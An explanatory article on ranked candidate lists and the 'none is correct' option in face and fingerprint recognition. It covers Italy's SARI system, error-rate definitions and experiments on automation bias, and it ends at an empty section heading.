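# Ranked candidates and the "none is correct" option in human-checked image recognition

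## How a ranked list of possible matches is made and used

Image-recognition software often gives its user several possible answers. A police officer trying to identify an unknown face gets a page of similar faces, and a naturalist who uploads a photograph of a beetle gets a short list of species. The most similar or most probable answer normally comes first. The user then looks through the list and either picks an answer or decides that none of them is correct. The image to be identified is called the *probe*, and the list of possible answers is called the *candidate list*.

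A person checks the candidates because the software makes mistakes. The usual hope is that offering several candidates, with the option to reject them all, will also prevent automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated suggestion instead of searching and judging for oneself.

### One search, from camera frame to decision

The Italian police run their face searches on SARI (*Sistema Automatico Riconoscimento Immagini*, or automatic image recognition system), which went into service in September 2018. An officer starts a search by choosing and uploading a picture of an unknown person, typically a frame from a security camera. The software locates the face, straightens it and shrinks it. According to the US National Academies' report *Facial Recognition Technology* (2024), current algorithms typically work on face images between 112 and 256 pixels wide, which are too coarse to show hair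 or skin pores. A neural network then converts the pixels into a *template*, a vector of numbers. Its developers have trained it on many photographs of the same people, so that pictures of one person give similar vectors despite changes in lighting or pose, and pictures of different people give dissimilar ones.

Every photograph in the *gallery*, the store of images of known people, already has a template of its own. The software compares the probe's template with these and computes a *likeness score* for each. Developers generally keep the exact method secret, but it comes down to a distance or an angle between two vectors. For vectors **a** and **b**, the cosine of the angle is

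cos θ = (**a** · **b**) / (‖**a**‖ ‖**b**‖)

Cosine similarity equals 1 when two vectors point the same way and falls as they diverge. The software then sorts the gallery by this score, highest first.

SARI's gallery consists of the photographs in the police fingerprint database. It holds about 20 million photographs of about 10 million people, according to a chapter by Giovanni Tessitore of the forensic police in Di Simone, Mangiaracina and Parlato's *120 anni di polizia scientifica*. Those people include asylum seekers and anyone renewing a residence permit, as Carrer (2025) notes in *SARI Schedatura del Dipartimento di Pubblica Sicurezza e Riconoscimento Facciale*. The gallery excludes passport and identity-card photographs, according to *Mettiamoci la faccia*, a 2022 article in the State Police magazine Poliziamoderna. Because one person may have several photographs on file, the Interior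 Ministry's specification for the system, *Capitolato tecnico* (Ministero dell'Interno, 2016), required SARI to group them by person and show only the best-scoring one from each group.

The officer gets 50 faces. *Testing the effects of presentation modality and presence of similarity percentages* (Naser, Tessitore and colleagues, 2026) describes how they appear on screen. Each face has a similarity percentage, and the officer can view four at a time over thirteen screens or eight at a time over seven. Clicking on a face opens it side by side with the probe. The officer can return to the list as often as necessary and should decide only after going through all the candidates. SARI never declares a match. A face the officer picks out is an investigative lead, as it was after a stabbing at Rome's Termini station in 2022. It can serve as evidence only after an expert has compared the two faces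 feature by feature and graded the result on a seven-point scale.

Developers choose their own scales for match scores, and the National Academies note that no standard governs the values. Some scales run from 0 to 1, others from 0 to 100 or even 0 to 19,000. A score of 90% does not mean a 90% chance that the two people are the same, nor is it a percentage of "accuracy", though Carrer describes it that way. A low score does not prove that two people are different, since a blurred picture of the right person can score as low as a sharp picture of a stranger.

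Another reason for caution is that a likeness score does not show how many other people would have come just as close. Tessitore's chapter in Di Simone and colleagues explains this using heights instead of faces. Suppose a camera shows a man of about 174 cm and the suspect measures 176 cm. In another case, the figures are 200 and 202 cm. The gap is 2 cm both times, but the agreement in the second case is much stronger evidence because few Italian men are that tall.

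Systems usually cut off the sorted list either after a fixed number of candidates or at a minimum score, called a threshold. Patrick Grother of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency that tests these algorithms, illustrates both rules with a search whose eight best scores run from 3.142 down to 0.016. With a fixed number of eight, the reviewer sees all of them, while a threshold of 3.0 leaves only the candidate at 3.142 and excludes the runner-up at 2.998. A casino that checks its guests against a file of known cheats needs a threshold, because most guests are not in the file and staff cannot review a list for each of them. Criminal investigators normally use a fixed number and no threshold, because a weak match may be their only lead. The National Academies give the example of a badly blurred photograph that NIST searched against 12 million people. One algorithm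 ranked the right person 16th and another ranked them 42nd. A list of fifty would have included the right person both times, along with 49 wrong faces.

### Galleries and fixed labels

A face search is a form of *retrieval*, in which the software looks for stored images that resemble the probe. Fingerprint searches and searches for an individual animal in a catalogue of known ones work the same way. A person can do more of the work in these searches than in a face search. In the Italian fingerprint system, for example, an examiner marks the characteristic points of the print before the search and makes the comparison after it, according to another chapter in Di Simone and colleagues. The chapter gives this as the reason the "A" in the system's name, AFIS, stands for "automated" and not "automatic".

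Software that names species or diseases usually uses *classification* instead of searching a gallery of individuals. It gives a *class probability* to each of a fixed set of labels learned in training. An operator can add a person to a gallery by storing one more template, but developers generally have to retrain a classifier to add a species. The class probabilities normally add up to 1 across the labels, so a classifier trained only on birds will still rank a bird first when the photograph shows a squirrel. A class probability looks more like a real chance than a likeness score does, but it may be poorly calibrated, meaning that far fewer than 90% of the images whose top label has a probability of 90% may be labelled correctly. Some classifiers list more labels when the model is less certain, and statisticians call the resulting list a prediction set.

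A face search is *closed* if the right answer must be in the gallery and *open* if it may be missing. A boarding gate that compares each passenger with the people booked on the flight runs a nearly closed search. A police search is open because the police may never have photographed the man seen on camera. White, Dunn and colleagues discuss searches for fraud in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (2015), a study of passport checks, and observe that in many forensic and security applications the person sought is very rarely on the list.

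According to the National Academies, face recognition algorithms cannot currently report that a person is absent from the gallery without becoming worse at finding people who are present. If the software always returns a fixed number of candidates, the list is full whether or not the person is in the gallery, so the reviewer has to notice when none of the candidates is correct.

### The possible answers to a list of five

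A list might rank five candidates, A to E, by likeness. It is a *target-present list* if one of them, here C, is the right person, and a *target-absent list* if none of them is. The reviewer can pick a candidate, reject the whole list or, where the system allows it, give a name from outside the list.

| Reviewer's answer | C is the right person | The right person is not on the list |
|---|---|---|
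| A, the first candidate | false pick | false pick |
| C | hit | false pick |
| B, D or E | false pick | false pick |
| "None is correct" | miss | correct rejection |
| A name from outside the list | wrong | right or wrong, depending on the name |

The terms "hit", "miss" and "correct rejection" come from White and colleagues, who call a false pick from a target-present list a misidentification. The two columns describe the list, not the gallery. If the right person is in the gallery but ranks sixth, a list of five is target-absent, and a reviewer who rejects it is correct even though the search failed.

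Every answer in the table except A is an *override*, a departure from the system's first candidate. A reviewer who picks C over A accepts that the correct answer is on the list and disagrees only with the order. A reviewer who rejects the list makes the stronger claim that all five candidates are wrong, and leaves the probe unidentified. A reviewer can also supply their own answer, which is the only way to get a correct identification from a target-absent list. A naturalist who knows beetles can often do this, but an officer looking at a stranger's face rarely can, unless they recognize it from another case.

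An override can correct the machine or introduce an error. In the table, C is the right person, so only one override is right; if A had been the right person, every override would have been wrong. The National Academies report that, with good photographs, today's algorithms put the right person first in a high proportion of searches. On target-present lists of that kind, a reviewer who overrides often will mostly replace right answers with wrong ones. On a target-absent list, accepting the first candidate is always wrong. The same override rate can therefore be a good or bad sign, depending on how often the right person is on the list and at what rank, so a study that reports only that rate doesn't show whether the overrides helped.

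### Two error rates

Engineers measure the software's part with two rates. They call a search *mated* if the gallery contains the right person (the "mate") and *non-mated* if it does not. In the notation of NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019), N is the number of people in the gallery, R the number of candidates examined and T the threshold. Cuellar, To and Mehrotra (2026), in *Accuracy and fairness of facial recognition technology in real-world, low-quality police images*, give the definitions in terms of distance between templates. In terms of likeness scores they read as follows:

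**False positive identification rate:** FPIR(N, T) = non-mated searches that return one or more candidates scoring T or higher ÷ all non-mated searches

**False negative identification rate:** FNIR(N, R, T) = mated searches in which the mate is outside the top R ranks or scores below T ÷ all mated searches

Suppose a laboratory runs 1,000 mated and 1,000 non-mated searches with R = 5. In 40 of the mated searches the mate is outside the top five, and in another 30 it is in the top five but below the threshold. The FNIR is therefore 70 in 1,000, or 7%. If 20 of the non-mated searches return any candidates, the FPIR is 2%, whether each of those 20 returned one wrong face or five. A higher threshold lowers the FPIR and raises the FNIR. With no threshold, every non-mated search returns a full list, so the FPIR is 100%. Criminal investigations normally use no threshold, which leaves the reviewer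 as the only protection against a false identification.

The chance of finding a person who is in the gallery is (1 − FNIR) multiplied by the reviewer's hit rate on lists that include that person, so a low FNIR alone does not guarantee that the system works well. The algorithm that White and colleagues used had placed the right person among the top eight in about 90% of benchmark searches of 1.6 million police photographs. If reviewers picked the right person from 80% of those lists, they would find the person in about 72% of searches.

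### Why large galleries produce look-alikes

Let p be the chance that a comparison between two different people scores above the threshold, and suppose that the comparisons are independent. The probability of at least one false match in a non-mated search of N people is then

1 − (1 − p)^N

Suppose p, the chance of a false match in each comparison, is one in a million, and the gallery holds one million people. A search for someone who is not in the gallery then has a 0.999999^1,000,000, or about 0.37, chance of producing no false matches. So about 63% of such searches will produce at least one. With 100,000 people in the gallery, the figure is under 10%. With ten million, roughly the number in SARI, it is above 99.99%, and p would have to be about one in a billion to bring it down to 1%.

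NIST's *Relating 1:1 and 1:N False Positive Rates* (2022) warns that this formula does not apply to an important group of search algorithms, which do not carry out N separate comparisons. For unrelated people, false matches are also less of a problem than the formula may suggest, because the highest wrong score rises only slowly as the gallery grows. The National Academies compare this to height, since the tallest person among 10,000 is taller than the tallest among 1,000, but not by much. A slightly higher threshold can offset the rise in scores.

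When the person in the probe photograph is not in the gallery, a search can rank a relative first. In one test, the gallery held a photograph of a woman along with 12 million unrelated people, and the probe was a picture of her sister. Every algorithm ranked the woman first. A suitable score threshold would have excluded her, but identical twins, who make up about 0.4% of US births, almost always score too high to be excluded this way.

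A bigger gallery makes the wrong faces on a fixed-length list look more like the probe, though it does not add more of them. The closest matches from ten million people are harder to tell apart than fifty random strangers. SARI's specification lets officers narrow the search by sex, height and other details, which shrinks the gallery, but a mistaken detail can remove the right person. Cuellar and colleagues cite recent work suggesting that newer algorithms return wrong candidates who look more plausible to the human eye, so better software does not necessarily make the reviewer's job easier.

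## Automation bias and the argument for the design

Reviewers need to be sceptical when the wrong faces on a list look plausible, but knowing that a computer selected the faces may make them less so. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the experiments on this problem and distinguished two kinds of error that automation bias produces: errors of commission, in which a person acts on a wrong suggestion, and errors of omission, in which a person misses something because the automation did not point it out.

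An officer who picks the wrong man because the software ranked him first commits an error of commission. Errors of omission are harder to spot in a face search. Suppose an officer goes through fifty faces, correctly rejects them all, and notes in the file that the robber is unknown to the police, but the robber was in the gallery at rank 61. The "none is correct" option can protect against the first error but not the second, since the officer used it properly and still drew a false conclusion from the robber's absence among the fifty faces.

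The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes automation bias as relying too much on automated outputs while discounting information that contradicts them. It cites evidence of this bias in AI-assisted decisions, including medical diagnosis, but adds that its size and persistence appear to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable the user is. In one cited randomized experiment, 2,784 people did an annotation task with AI suggestions, and they were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort or when they viewed AI favourably. The report is about general-purpose AI, such as chatbots, so its conclusions apply to face and fingerprint searches only by analogy.

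### What automation bias is not

An officer is comparing a clear still of a shop robber with five faces ranked by software. The top candidate is the wrong man, and his ears are visibly different from the robber's. The officer shows automation bias if they overlook the difference, or explain it away, because the software ranked that candidate first.

Now suppose that a colleague, not software, left A's photograph on the officer's desk. The officer starts from A and judges everyone else against him. This is *anchoring*, the pull of a starting point on later judgments, and it can happen whether a person or a machine supplied that starting point. *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026) treats anchoring as one way AI advice leads people to rely on it too much, so anchoring and automation bias overlap. Researchers can separate them by keeping the suggestion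 the same and changing its supposed source. The paper reports that an earlier experiment did this with pairs of faces. Participants trusted the AI's judgment more than another person's, but they performed about equally well with either. Some of what looks like automation bias in face matching may therefore be a response to advice of any kind.

In another version, the software gives no scores, but the file shows that A has a conviction for robbery. The officer overestimates the resemblance as a result. Forensic psychologists call this *contextual bias*, and it can also occur without a machine. In one fingerprint study, examiners changed 17% of their earlier judgments of the same prints after hearing that the suspect had confessed or had an alibi.

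In *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, Stewart and Kukucka (2025) tested both biases on short candidate lists. They showed 149 American adults two probes from real criminal investigations, each with three similar-looking and presumably innocent people. Participants rated each face's similarity to the probe from 1 to 7, then picked one of the three or answered "none of them". In one task, the faces carried invented likeness scores of 98, 90 and 84, assigned at random. In the other, they carried randomly assigned notes saying that the person had convictions for similar crimes, was in prison when the crime took place, or had served in the Coast Guard.

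The scores changed how similar people rated the faces but not whom they picked. The face with a score of 98 received an average similarity rating of 4.2, against 3.6 for 90 and 3.2 for 84, yet each received about a third of the picks. The criminal record had a clear effect on picks: 51% of those who chose someone chose the man with the record, against 26% for the prisoner and 23% for the veteran. The difficulty of the faces may account for this difference between the tasks, so the results don't establish that case information is more dangerous than scores. The score task used White faces and the biography task Black faces, while most participants were White. Many participants also seem to have read the screens carelessly, since only 21 of the 149 made fewer than two errors on a six-item attention check.

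Following a machine is often sensible. Suppose the still is too blurred to show the ears, and the software has put the right person first in 95 of the last 100 comparable searches. An officer who cannot tell the faces apart is right to investigate A first, even if A turns out to be innocent. To demonstrate bias, a study has to show that people followed wrong suggestions despite evidence against them, or that they would have done better by ignoring the software. However, if an algorithm nearly always finds people who are in the gallery, that is not evidence of how reliable its first candidate is when the person is absent.

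In the final case, A is the robber and his ears match, but the officer rejects him because the software led the team to the wrong address last month. This is *algorithm aversion*, an unwarranted distrust of software. A design that made reviewers doubt every candidate would replace automation bias with algorithm aversion.

### What Google and Microsoft advise

Google PAIR's *Explainability + Trust*, a chapter of the company's People + AI Guidebook for designers, recommends showing the "N-best alternatives", meaning the few most likely answers, instead of an explicit confidence figure. It calls this approach especially useful when the model's confidence is low, because showing multiple options "prompts the user to rely on their own judgement". Its examples include a photograph that might be of New York, Tokyo or Los Angeles, and a plant that is most likely poison oak but might be maple or blackberry.

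Google PAIR cites no study for that sentence, although the chapter has a long list of references. According to a note above the list, the guidebook also draws on dozens of Google's own user studies, whose details are proprietary, so the claim may rest on good evidence that outsiders cannot check. Neither example offers "none of these" as an answer, so the advice covers only half of the design. Google PAIR is more cautious about percentages, warning that a misleadingly high confidence figure may lead users to accept a result blindly. It also tells designers to test how many alternatives to show.

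Microsoft's *Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction* (Amershi, Weld and colleagues, 2019) sets out 18 rules for products that use AI. Guideline 8 is "Make it easy to dismiss or ignore undesired AI system services," and Guideline 9 is "Make it easy to edit, refine, or recover when the AI system is wrong." A reject button is a form of dismissal, and a box for typing another name is a form of correction. Under Guideline 10, a system should ask for clarification or do less when in doubt. The paper's example is a phone keyboard that offers three or four words instead of completing the word itself. This resembles a candidate list, but the guideline concerns doubt "about a user's goals". In a face search, the officer's goal is clear and the doubt is about who is in the picture.

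The Microsoft team collected 168 recommendations from products, articles and research, reduced them to 20 guidelines, and cut those to 18 after trying them on 13 products and features. The team then asked 49 design practitioners to look for examples in 20 popular products. The practitioners found 313 cases where a product applied a guideline and 277 where it violated one. The study established that the guidelines were relevant and mostly clear, but it did not measure whether people who used the compliant products caught more mistakes.

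A follow-up study, *Assessing Human-AI Interaction Early through Factorial Surveys* (Li, Vorvoreanu and colleagues, 2023), came closer to testing ordinary users. In it, 1,300 people read short descriptions of fictional office software that either followed or broke a guideline, and that worked either well or badly. They said which product they preferred and how much they trusted it. Those who preferred the compliant versions often mentioned having more control. Li and colleagues regarded the guidelines as already supported by earlier research and did not set out to show that they work. They also avoided medical and other high-stakes products because experts should evaluate those. Their results show what people like in office software, which is weak evidence about what helps an officer reject an incorrect face match.

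Microsoft calls the rules "evidence-based best practices" on its web page *Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction*. That is fair if the evidence concerns relevance, clarity and preference. Easy correction also has support from the annotation experiment that Bengio and colleagues cite, in which people left errors in place when correcting them took extra effort. Neither company's guidance contains a comparable result showing that a ranked list with a reject option leads people to catch more of a system's errors.

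### The argument, premise by premise

Neither company sets out the whole case for the design. Assembled from their advice and from the research on automation bias, it runs as follows:

1. People readily accept a single answer.
2. Several candidates show them that the software is uncertain.
3. Comparing the candidates makes them look at the images.
4. An explicit "none is correct" makes refusal a legitimate answer.
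5. So fewer of the machine's errors get through.

The first premise has good support. Kokje and colleagues report that studies consistently find that people make worse decisions with wrong AI advice than with no advice. But a system that offers a single answer can still let people reject it. At a passport desk, for example, the checker can answer "no" when asked whether the photograph and the traveller are the same person. Someone answering at random would reject a single candidate half the time, but would choose "none" on a list of five candidates only one time in six. Whatever draws people to a single suggestion may also draw them to the first candidate on a ranked list.

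A fair test would use the same images and algorithm for two groups. One group would see only the first candidate and answer yes or no, and the other would see five candidates and a "none" option. If the premise is right, the first group should accept a wrong first candidate more often. The experimenters would also have to count how often each group accepts a correct first candidate, as well as a wrong one, because people who accept everything and people who accept only correct candidates give the same answers when the software is right.

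A list of New York, Tokyo and Los Angeles shows the user that the software has not narrowed the answer to one city, but it also implies that the photograph shows one of the three. This encourages the user to wonder which candidate is right, when it may be more important to ask whether any of them is. Fixed-length lists are worse because they contain the same number of candidates however uncertain the model is. Only a prediction set, which gets longer as the model becomes less certain, indicates uncertainty by its length.

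Researchers could check this premise by asking people, after each list, to estimate the chance that the first candidate is correct and the chance that the right answer is missing. If lists reveal uncertainty, both estimates should match the true frequencies more closely than those of people who saw a single answer. But people might understand the uncertainty and still not act on it. In the earlier face-matching studies that Kokje and colleagues review, adding similarity scores to an AI's verdict did not make people less likely to follow it when it was wrong.

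The argument depends most on the third premise, because a reviewer who does not look cannot catch anything. Bengio and colleagues lend it some support when they report that slow, deliberate thinking can counteract anchoring on a first suggestion. But a reviewer can compare candidates with one another without checking any of them against the probe, which psychologists who study police line-ups call relative judgment. One of five faces will always look most like the robber's, even if the robber is not among them, whereas a reviewer who asks whether each face is the robber's can reject all five.

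Across Stewart and Kukucka's pilot and main studies, only one candidate had an average similarity rating above the middle of the scale, so participants generally did not think the faces looked much like the probe. Yet 74% of participants in the score task and 57% in the biography task picked one of the faces as the criminal. Some may have found their own choice convincing despite the low averages, but the fact that a majority picked a face suggests that many were choosing the best one available rather than one they believed was the criminal's.

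Looking longer doesn't guarantee an accurate judgment either. Stewart and Kukucka describe an experiment in which fingerprint examiners spent more time on whichever print was at the top of a shuffled list, and also declared it a match more often, whether or not it was. A list also takes more work to review than a single answer, and extra work led the annotators to leave errors uncorrected. Researchers could test the premise that comparison amounts to checking by logging which candidates each reviewer opens beside the probe and seeing whether thorough reviewers reject more target-absent lists. A better test would randomly assign people either to pick the best match or to record "same" or "different" for every candidate before choosing. If the premise is right, the second procedure should make no difference.

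The "none" option is meant to solve this problem by showing reviewers that they may reject every candidate. Stewart and Kukucka's participants had that option, and it was the correct answer for both lists. A quarter of them chose it in the score task and 44% in the biography task. The option was not enough by itself, but the study had no version without it, so we can't tell how many more participants would otherwise have picked an innocent face.

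One possible reason is that reviewers take the list itself as a sign that the answer is in it. An officer who submits a picture and gets back fifty faces with percentages may well assume that the search has found something. In *Decision-Making Framing in Facial Image Comparison*, Baker and Bindemann (2025) studied how much such expectations and the wording of the options affect judgments. In their first experiment, 90 people judged 40 pairs of faces. One group answered "same" or "different", another "same" or "not same", and a third "same" or "proceed to next trial". They expected the last two pairs of options to attract more "same" responses by making "same" look like the normal answer, but found no such effect in any of their three experiments. In the third, they also varied the share of pairs that showed the same person, from 50% to 80%, and people answered "same" more often when that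 share was higher.

This is discouraging for the fourth premise, since it suggests that a reviewer's readiness to refuse depends more on how often refusal has been right than on how the button is worded. But it is not decisive, because the study used pairs of faces instead of lists, and every group had some way of refusing, so it compared labels and did not test whether having a reject option matters. The null result in the first experiment was also weak on the measure that matters most here, people's readiness to say "same", because the data were only about 2.6 times as likely if wording had no effect as if it had one. A direct test would give people identical lists with no reject option, with an inconspicuous one, and with one as large as the candidates' pictures, and would tell some of them how often the right person is missing. It would have to record misses as well as correct rejections,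 because a prominent "none" button may also attract people who are tired of looking.

If reviewers learn from how often "none is correct" is the right choice, the setting will make a large difference. Someone whose lists nearly always contain the correct candidate will come to expect it. A police officer whose lists rarely contain it could learn to be wary, but only by finding out which past picks were wrong. Stewart and Kukucka point out that experience improves accuracy only when it comes with feedback.

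### From the premises to the conclusion

Even if all four premises are true, the total number of errors might rise while fewer of the machine's errors get through. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 searches put the right person first and the other 100 produce target-absent lists. With a single answer, reviewers accept all 900 right candidates and 70 of the 100 wrong ones. With a list and a "none" option, they accept a wrong candidate in only 40 of the 100, which prevents 30 errors. But if the same wariness leads them to reject the right person in 5% of the other 900 searches, they add 45 errors. Whether the outcome is worse overall depends on how much harm each kind of error does. A false pick may send the police to an innocent person, while a miss leaves a crime unsolved. Kokje and colleagues observed a similar trade-off. When they delayed the AI's advice, people relied less on wrong advice but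 rejected more correct advice.

A list also gives the reviewer more chances to make a mistake than a single candidate does, because each additional wrong face could be mistaken for the person in the probe. If a reviewer has a 10% chance of mistaking any one look-alike for that person, and the judgments are independent, the chance of at least one mistake in a list of five wrong candidates is 41%. Real figures will differ, because candidates lower down the list usually look less similar and a reviewer's judgments of them are not independent. But a list still has to make the reviewer careful enough to offset the added risk.

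In everyday police use, it is hard to tell when a reviewer has picked the wrong person. A traditional line-up places one suspect among *fillers*, people whom the police know to be innocent, so a witness who picks a filler has clearly made a mistake. On a candidate list, everyone is a possible suspect, and any pick produces a lead. Stewart and Kukucka borrow a description of line-ups made up entirely of suspects as "a multiple-choice test with no wrong answer". They suggest adding known-innocent faces to candidate lists, such as those of people who resemble the probe image but died before the crime. Police forces could then count how often reviewers pick someone who cannot be guilty, which would test the argument's conclusion on real searches.

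### What is there to override if the system only ranks?

When a passport gate declares a match, the officer can overrule that decision. SARI, the Italian police system, ranks candidates without ever declaring a match. Mueller and colleagues (2024), in *Automated face recognition assists with low-prevalence face identity mismatches*, distinguish between people who oversee a face recognition system's decisions and people who use the system as an aid to their own. An officer with a SARI list belongs to the second group. Taken literally, the ranking means that candidate A's template is closer to the probe's than candidate B's is. An officer can pick candidate C, or reject everyone, without disputing that. On this reading, the officer has nothing to override, and a developer could argue that every false pick is entirely the officer's mistake.

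That reading leaves out the fact that the software has already selected which fifty of some ten million people the officer will see. The officer cannot reverse that selection by studying the list, because the excluded faces are not on it. The officer can only run another search with a different picture or different filters. The error of omission at rank 61 occurs because an officer who trusts the first result has no reason to search again.

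The literal reading also depends on people treating a ranking as a neutral way of sorting pictures. Stewart and Kukucka's participants did not treat likeness scores as neutral. They saw a closer resemblance in a face with a higher score, even though the scores were assigned at random. Counting every departure from the first candidate as an override is therefore a useful measure of behaviour, even if the software does not identify anyone. Researchers can test whether a particular ranking works as advice by showing reviewers the same faces in a different order or with different scores. If the reviewers' choices change with the order or scores, the ranking is acting as a recommendation, even if it is not described as one in the system's manual.

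## How order, likeness scores and screen layout affect the choice

The largest test of whether a candidate's rank influences reviewers used fingerprints. In *Quantified Assessment of AFIS Contextual Information on Accuracy and Reliability*, Dror and Wertheim (2011) ran three experiments on working examiners who believed they were doing ordinary casework. Two smaller studies varied the likeness scores and the screen layout in simulated face searches with untrained volunteers.

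### Moving the matching fingerprint

The 23 examiners in the first fingerprint experiment all did casework in forensic laboratories and were qualified to give expert evidence in court. They received the test lists as part of their normal work, without knowing they were tests. Dror and Wertheim considered this secrecy essential because the information attached to a case has less influence on examiners who know the case is invented.

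The researchers chose 160 probes, all fingerprints of medium or low quality for which they already had the matching print. A NIST search algorithm compared each probe with a gallery of just over 3,000 sets of fingerprints and returned a list of similar prints. Half of the lists had ten candidates and half had twenty. The researchers then inserted the matching print at the top of the list, near the top (second or third), near the bottom (eighth or fifteenth) or in last place, or they left it out. Different examiners received the same probe with the match in different places, so the prints could not explain any difference in how they judged that pair.

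Each examiner had to compare the probe with every candidate, even after finding a match, and record an identification, an exclusion or "inconclusive". Each examiner made 2,400 comparisons, for a total of 55,200. About half of the 3,680 lists (1,832) contained the matching print.

The examiners missed 27.4% of the matching prints. They wrongly excluded roughly 15% and called roughly 13% inconclusive. The miss rate varied little with position:

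| Place of the matching print | Missed by the examiner |
|---|---|
| First | 26.2% |
| Second or third | 28.3% |
| Eighth or fifteenth | 31.3% |
| Last | 26.3% |

Examiners found the match as often when it was listed last as when it was listed first. If position made no difference, gaps between positions as large as these would still appear by chance about one time in three (p = 0.336).

Position did affect how long they looked. They spent longest on a matching print when it was first and less time on the same print when it was lower down. The time recorded for last place was too high, because it included the button presses that closed the list, but it was still shorter than the time for first place. Short comparisons also tended to be wrong ones. Dror and Wertheim fitted a model in which the odds of a miss depend on the comparison time, *t*, and on whether the match is first. With rounded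 coefficients:

**Match in first place:** ln(odds of a miss) = 0.62 − 0.31 ln *t*

**Match lower down:** ln(odds of a miss) = 1.97 − 0.59 ln *t*

The matching print's position in the list affected how often examiners missed it when they worked quickly, but hardly at all when they took longer. If *t* is in seconds, an examiner who spends ten seconds on the matching print has a 48% chance of missing it when it is listed first and a 65% chance when it is lower down. After a minute, the chances are 34% and 39%, and a little after two minutes both are 29%.

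This is weaker evidence than the comparison of positions, because the researchers decided where each matching print went, while the examiners decided how long to look at it. An examiner who sees no resemblance may dismiss a print in ten seconds, in which case the misjudgment causes the short viewing time rather than resulting from it. Dror and Wertheim acknowledge that their data show only a correlation, but they conclude that spending less time on lower-ranked prints led to more missed identifications. If that effect were large, the miss rate should have been clearly higher for the lower positions, and it was not.

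The procedure may have limited the influence of rank, because examiners in this experiment had to go through the whole list. Some jurisdictions let examiners stop once they have found a match, so a look-alike in second place could keep them from seeing the right print in ninth.

### False picks near the top

Examiners declared a wrong print a match 49 times, or in 0.09% of comparisons, and these false picks clustered in the first and second positions on the list. In 37 of the 49 cases, the examiner had marked more than one print on the same list as a match, although examiners knew that a list could contain only one match. Dror and Wertheim suggested that these 37 may have been clerical errors, such as double-clicking a button, and analysed the data with and without them. The remaining 12 false picks, about one for every 300 lists, also clustered near the top.

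An examiner might make a false pick near the top of the list either because they trust the rank or because the algorithm puts the most similar prints first, and those are the easiest to mistake for a match. Dror and Wertheim describe inserting the matching print into each list but don't mention reshuffling the others, so the wrong candidates seem to have stayed in the algorithm's order. If so, the experiment separated the effect of rank from that of resemblance only for the matching prints.

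They reject this explanation because false picks also occurred on lists that contained the true match. They argue that resemblance would have caused false picks only when the match was absent. That doesn't follow, because the examiners judged every candidate separately, and one could mistake a close look-alike in first place for the match before reaching the real match in eighth. A poor-quality probe may also look more like a stranger's print than like another impression of the same finger.

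The cases they cite as their best evidence are also fragile. On the twenty-candidate lists that included the match, examiners made four false picks, each listed above the true match. All four disappear once the possible clerical errors are removed, which means that each examiner had also marked at least one other print, which may have been the right one.

The rate of false picks could be higher in real searches, because a gallery of 3,000 people contains few close look-alikes. Dror and Wertheim warn that they cannot tell how examiners would have done with candidates from a gallery of tens of millions.

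The first experiment was published as a journal article in 2012. Later summaries have often left out its null result, which was that examiners identified true matches about equally often whether they were listed first or last. Stewart and Kukucka, for example, write that the researchers randomized the order of the search results and that examiners more often matched whichever print was at the top, "regardless of whether it actually was" a match, which is wrong for true matches.

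### Reordered lists and altered scores

The other two fingerprint experiments used new prints. They could, in principle, separate the effect of rank from that of resemblance, because on some lists the researchers assigned candidates to ranks and scores at random. On some, they also widened the range of scores by raising the highest and lowering the lowest.

In the second experiment, examiners missed 24.8% of 1,224 matching prints. Reordering the list raised the odds of a miss by about 47%, while stretching the scores had no reliable effect. But reordering also lowered the average score of a matching print from 2,936 to 1,539, so examiners may have missed it because of its rank, its score or both.

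The third experiment had 1,832 matching prints, as many as the first, and examiners missed 15.6% of them. This time, reordering, stretching the scores and moving the match had no overall effect on misses. Examiners didn't spend longer on the match when it was at the top, but they did spend longer on candidates with higher scores. By adding and removing variables step by step, Dror and Wertheim built a model with several interactions between time, score and position. Some of its main effects were the opposite of what they had predicted. Selecting variables this way easily picks up chance patterns, so the model would need confirmation on new data.

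False picks were again rare, with 31 in the second experiment and 22 in the third. Those in the second experiment clustered near the top of the list, as before. Comparing the reordered lists with the original ones could have shown whether rank alone was responsible, but there were so few errors that the researchers analysed both kinds of list together. Reordering was associated with more false picks on the ten-candidate lists but not on the twenty-candidate lists.

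Dror and Wertheim conclude that ranking affects examiners more than scores do. Their first two experiments give some support for this, but the third gives very little. The best-supported finding is that professionals who had to examine every candidate usually recognized a matching print about as well at the bottom of the list as at the top, but still missed at least a sixth of the matches, and sometimes a quarter or more.

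### Invented scores and invented biographies

In Stewart and Kukucka's experiment with faces, people rated a face as more similar to the probe when its randomly assigned score was higher, but they were no more likely to pick it. Of the 110 people who picked one of the three innocent candidates, 38 chose the face marked 98, 35 the face marked 90 and 37 the face marked 84.

The three faces appeared in random order, but the first always had a score of 98, the second 90 and the third 84, so the higher ratings could be due to the score, to coming first, or to both. This flaw matters less for the picks, because a preference for high scores and a preference for the first face would both have favoured the same candidate, and that candidate gained no advantage. With only 110 picks, however, the true share for the face marked 98 could plausibly lie anywhere between 26% and 43%, so the study rules out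 a very strong effect but not a moderate one.

The score may have anchored people's ratings, leading them to rate a face higher without thinking it more likely to be the robber's. If so, the ratings exaggerate how much scores changed the way people saw the faces. Asking participants to judge each face "same" or "different" would have helped show whether this happened.

The invented biographies had nearly the opposite effect. They barely changed the ratings, which averaged 3.5 for the man with a record of similar crimes, 3.2 for the man in prison at the time and 3.1 for the veteran, but about half of those who picked someone chose the man with the record. The question was who had committed the crime, not only whose face matched, so some may have thought a criminal record relevant. Even so, using it biases a face comparison, because previous convictions don't make two photographs more alike.

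Stewart and Kukucka suspect that some of those who picked the prisoner noticed the word "incarcerated" but didn't work out what the dates implied, so a detail that should have cleared him may have counted against him.

More people correctly chose "none of them" in the biography task (43.6%) than in the score task (24.8%), but the different faces used in the two tasks may explain the gap. In a pilot study, students gave the score task's candidates average similarity ratings of 2.95 to 3.73 out of 7, and the biography task's candidates only 2.69 to 3.07, so the biography task's candidates were probably easier to reject.

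Stewart and Kukucka think their results understate the danger, because a search of millions of photographs would return much closer look-alikes. That is plausible, since people rely more on outside information when a comparison is hard. But neither list contained the right person, so the study could only find harm. It could not show whether a genuine score would also have helped people identify the right face.

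### Fifty faces in three layouts

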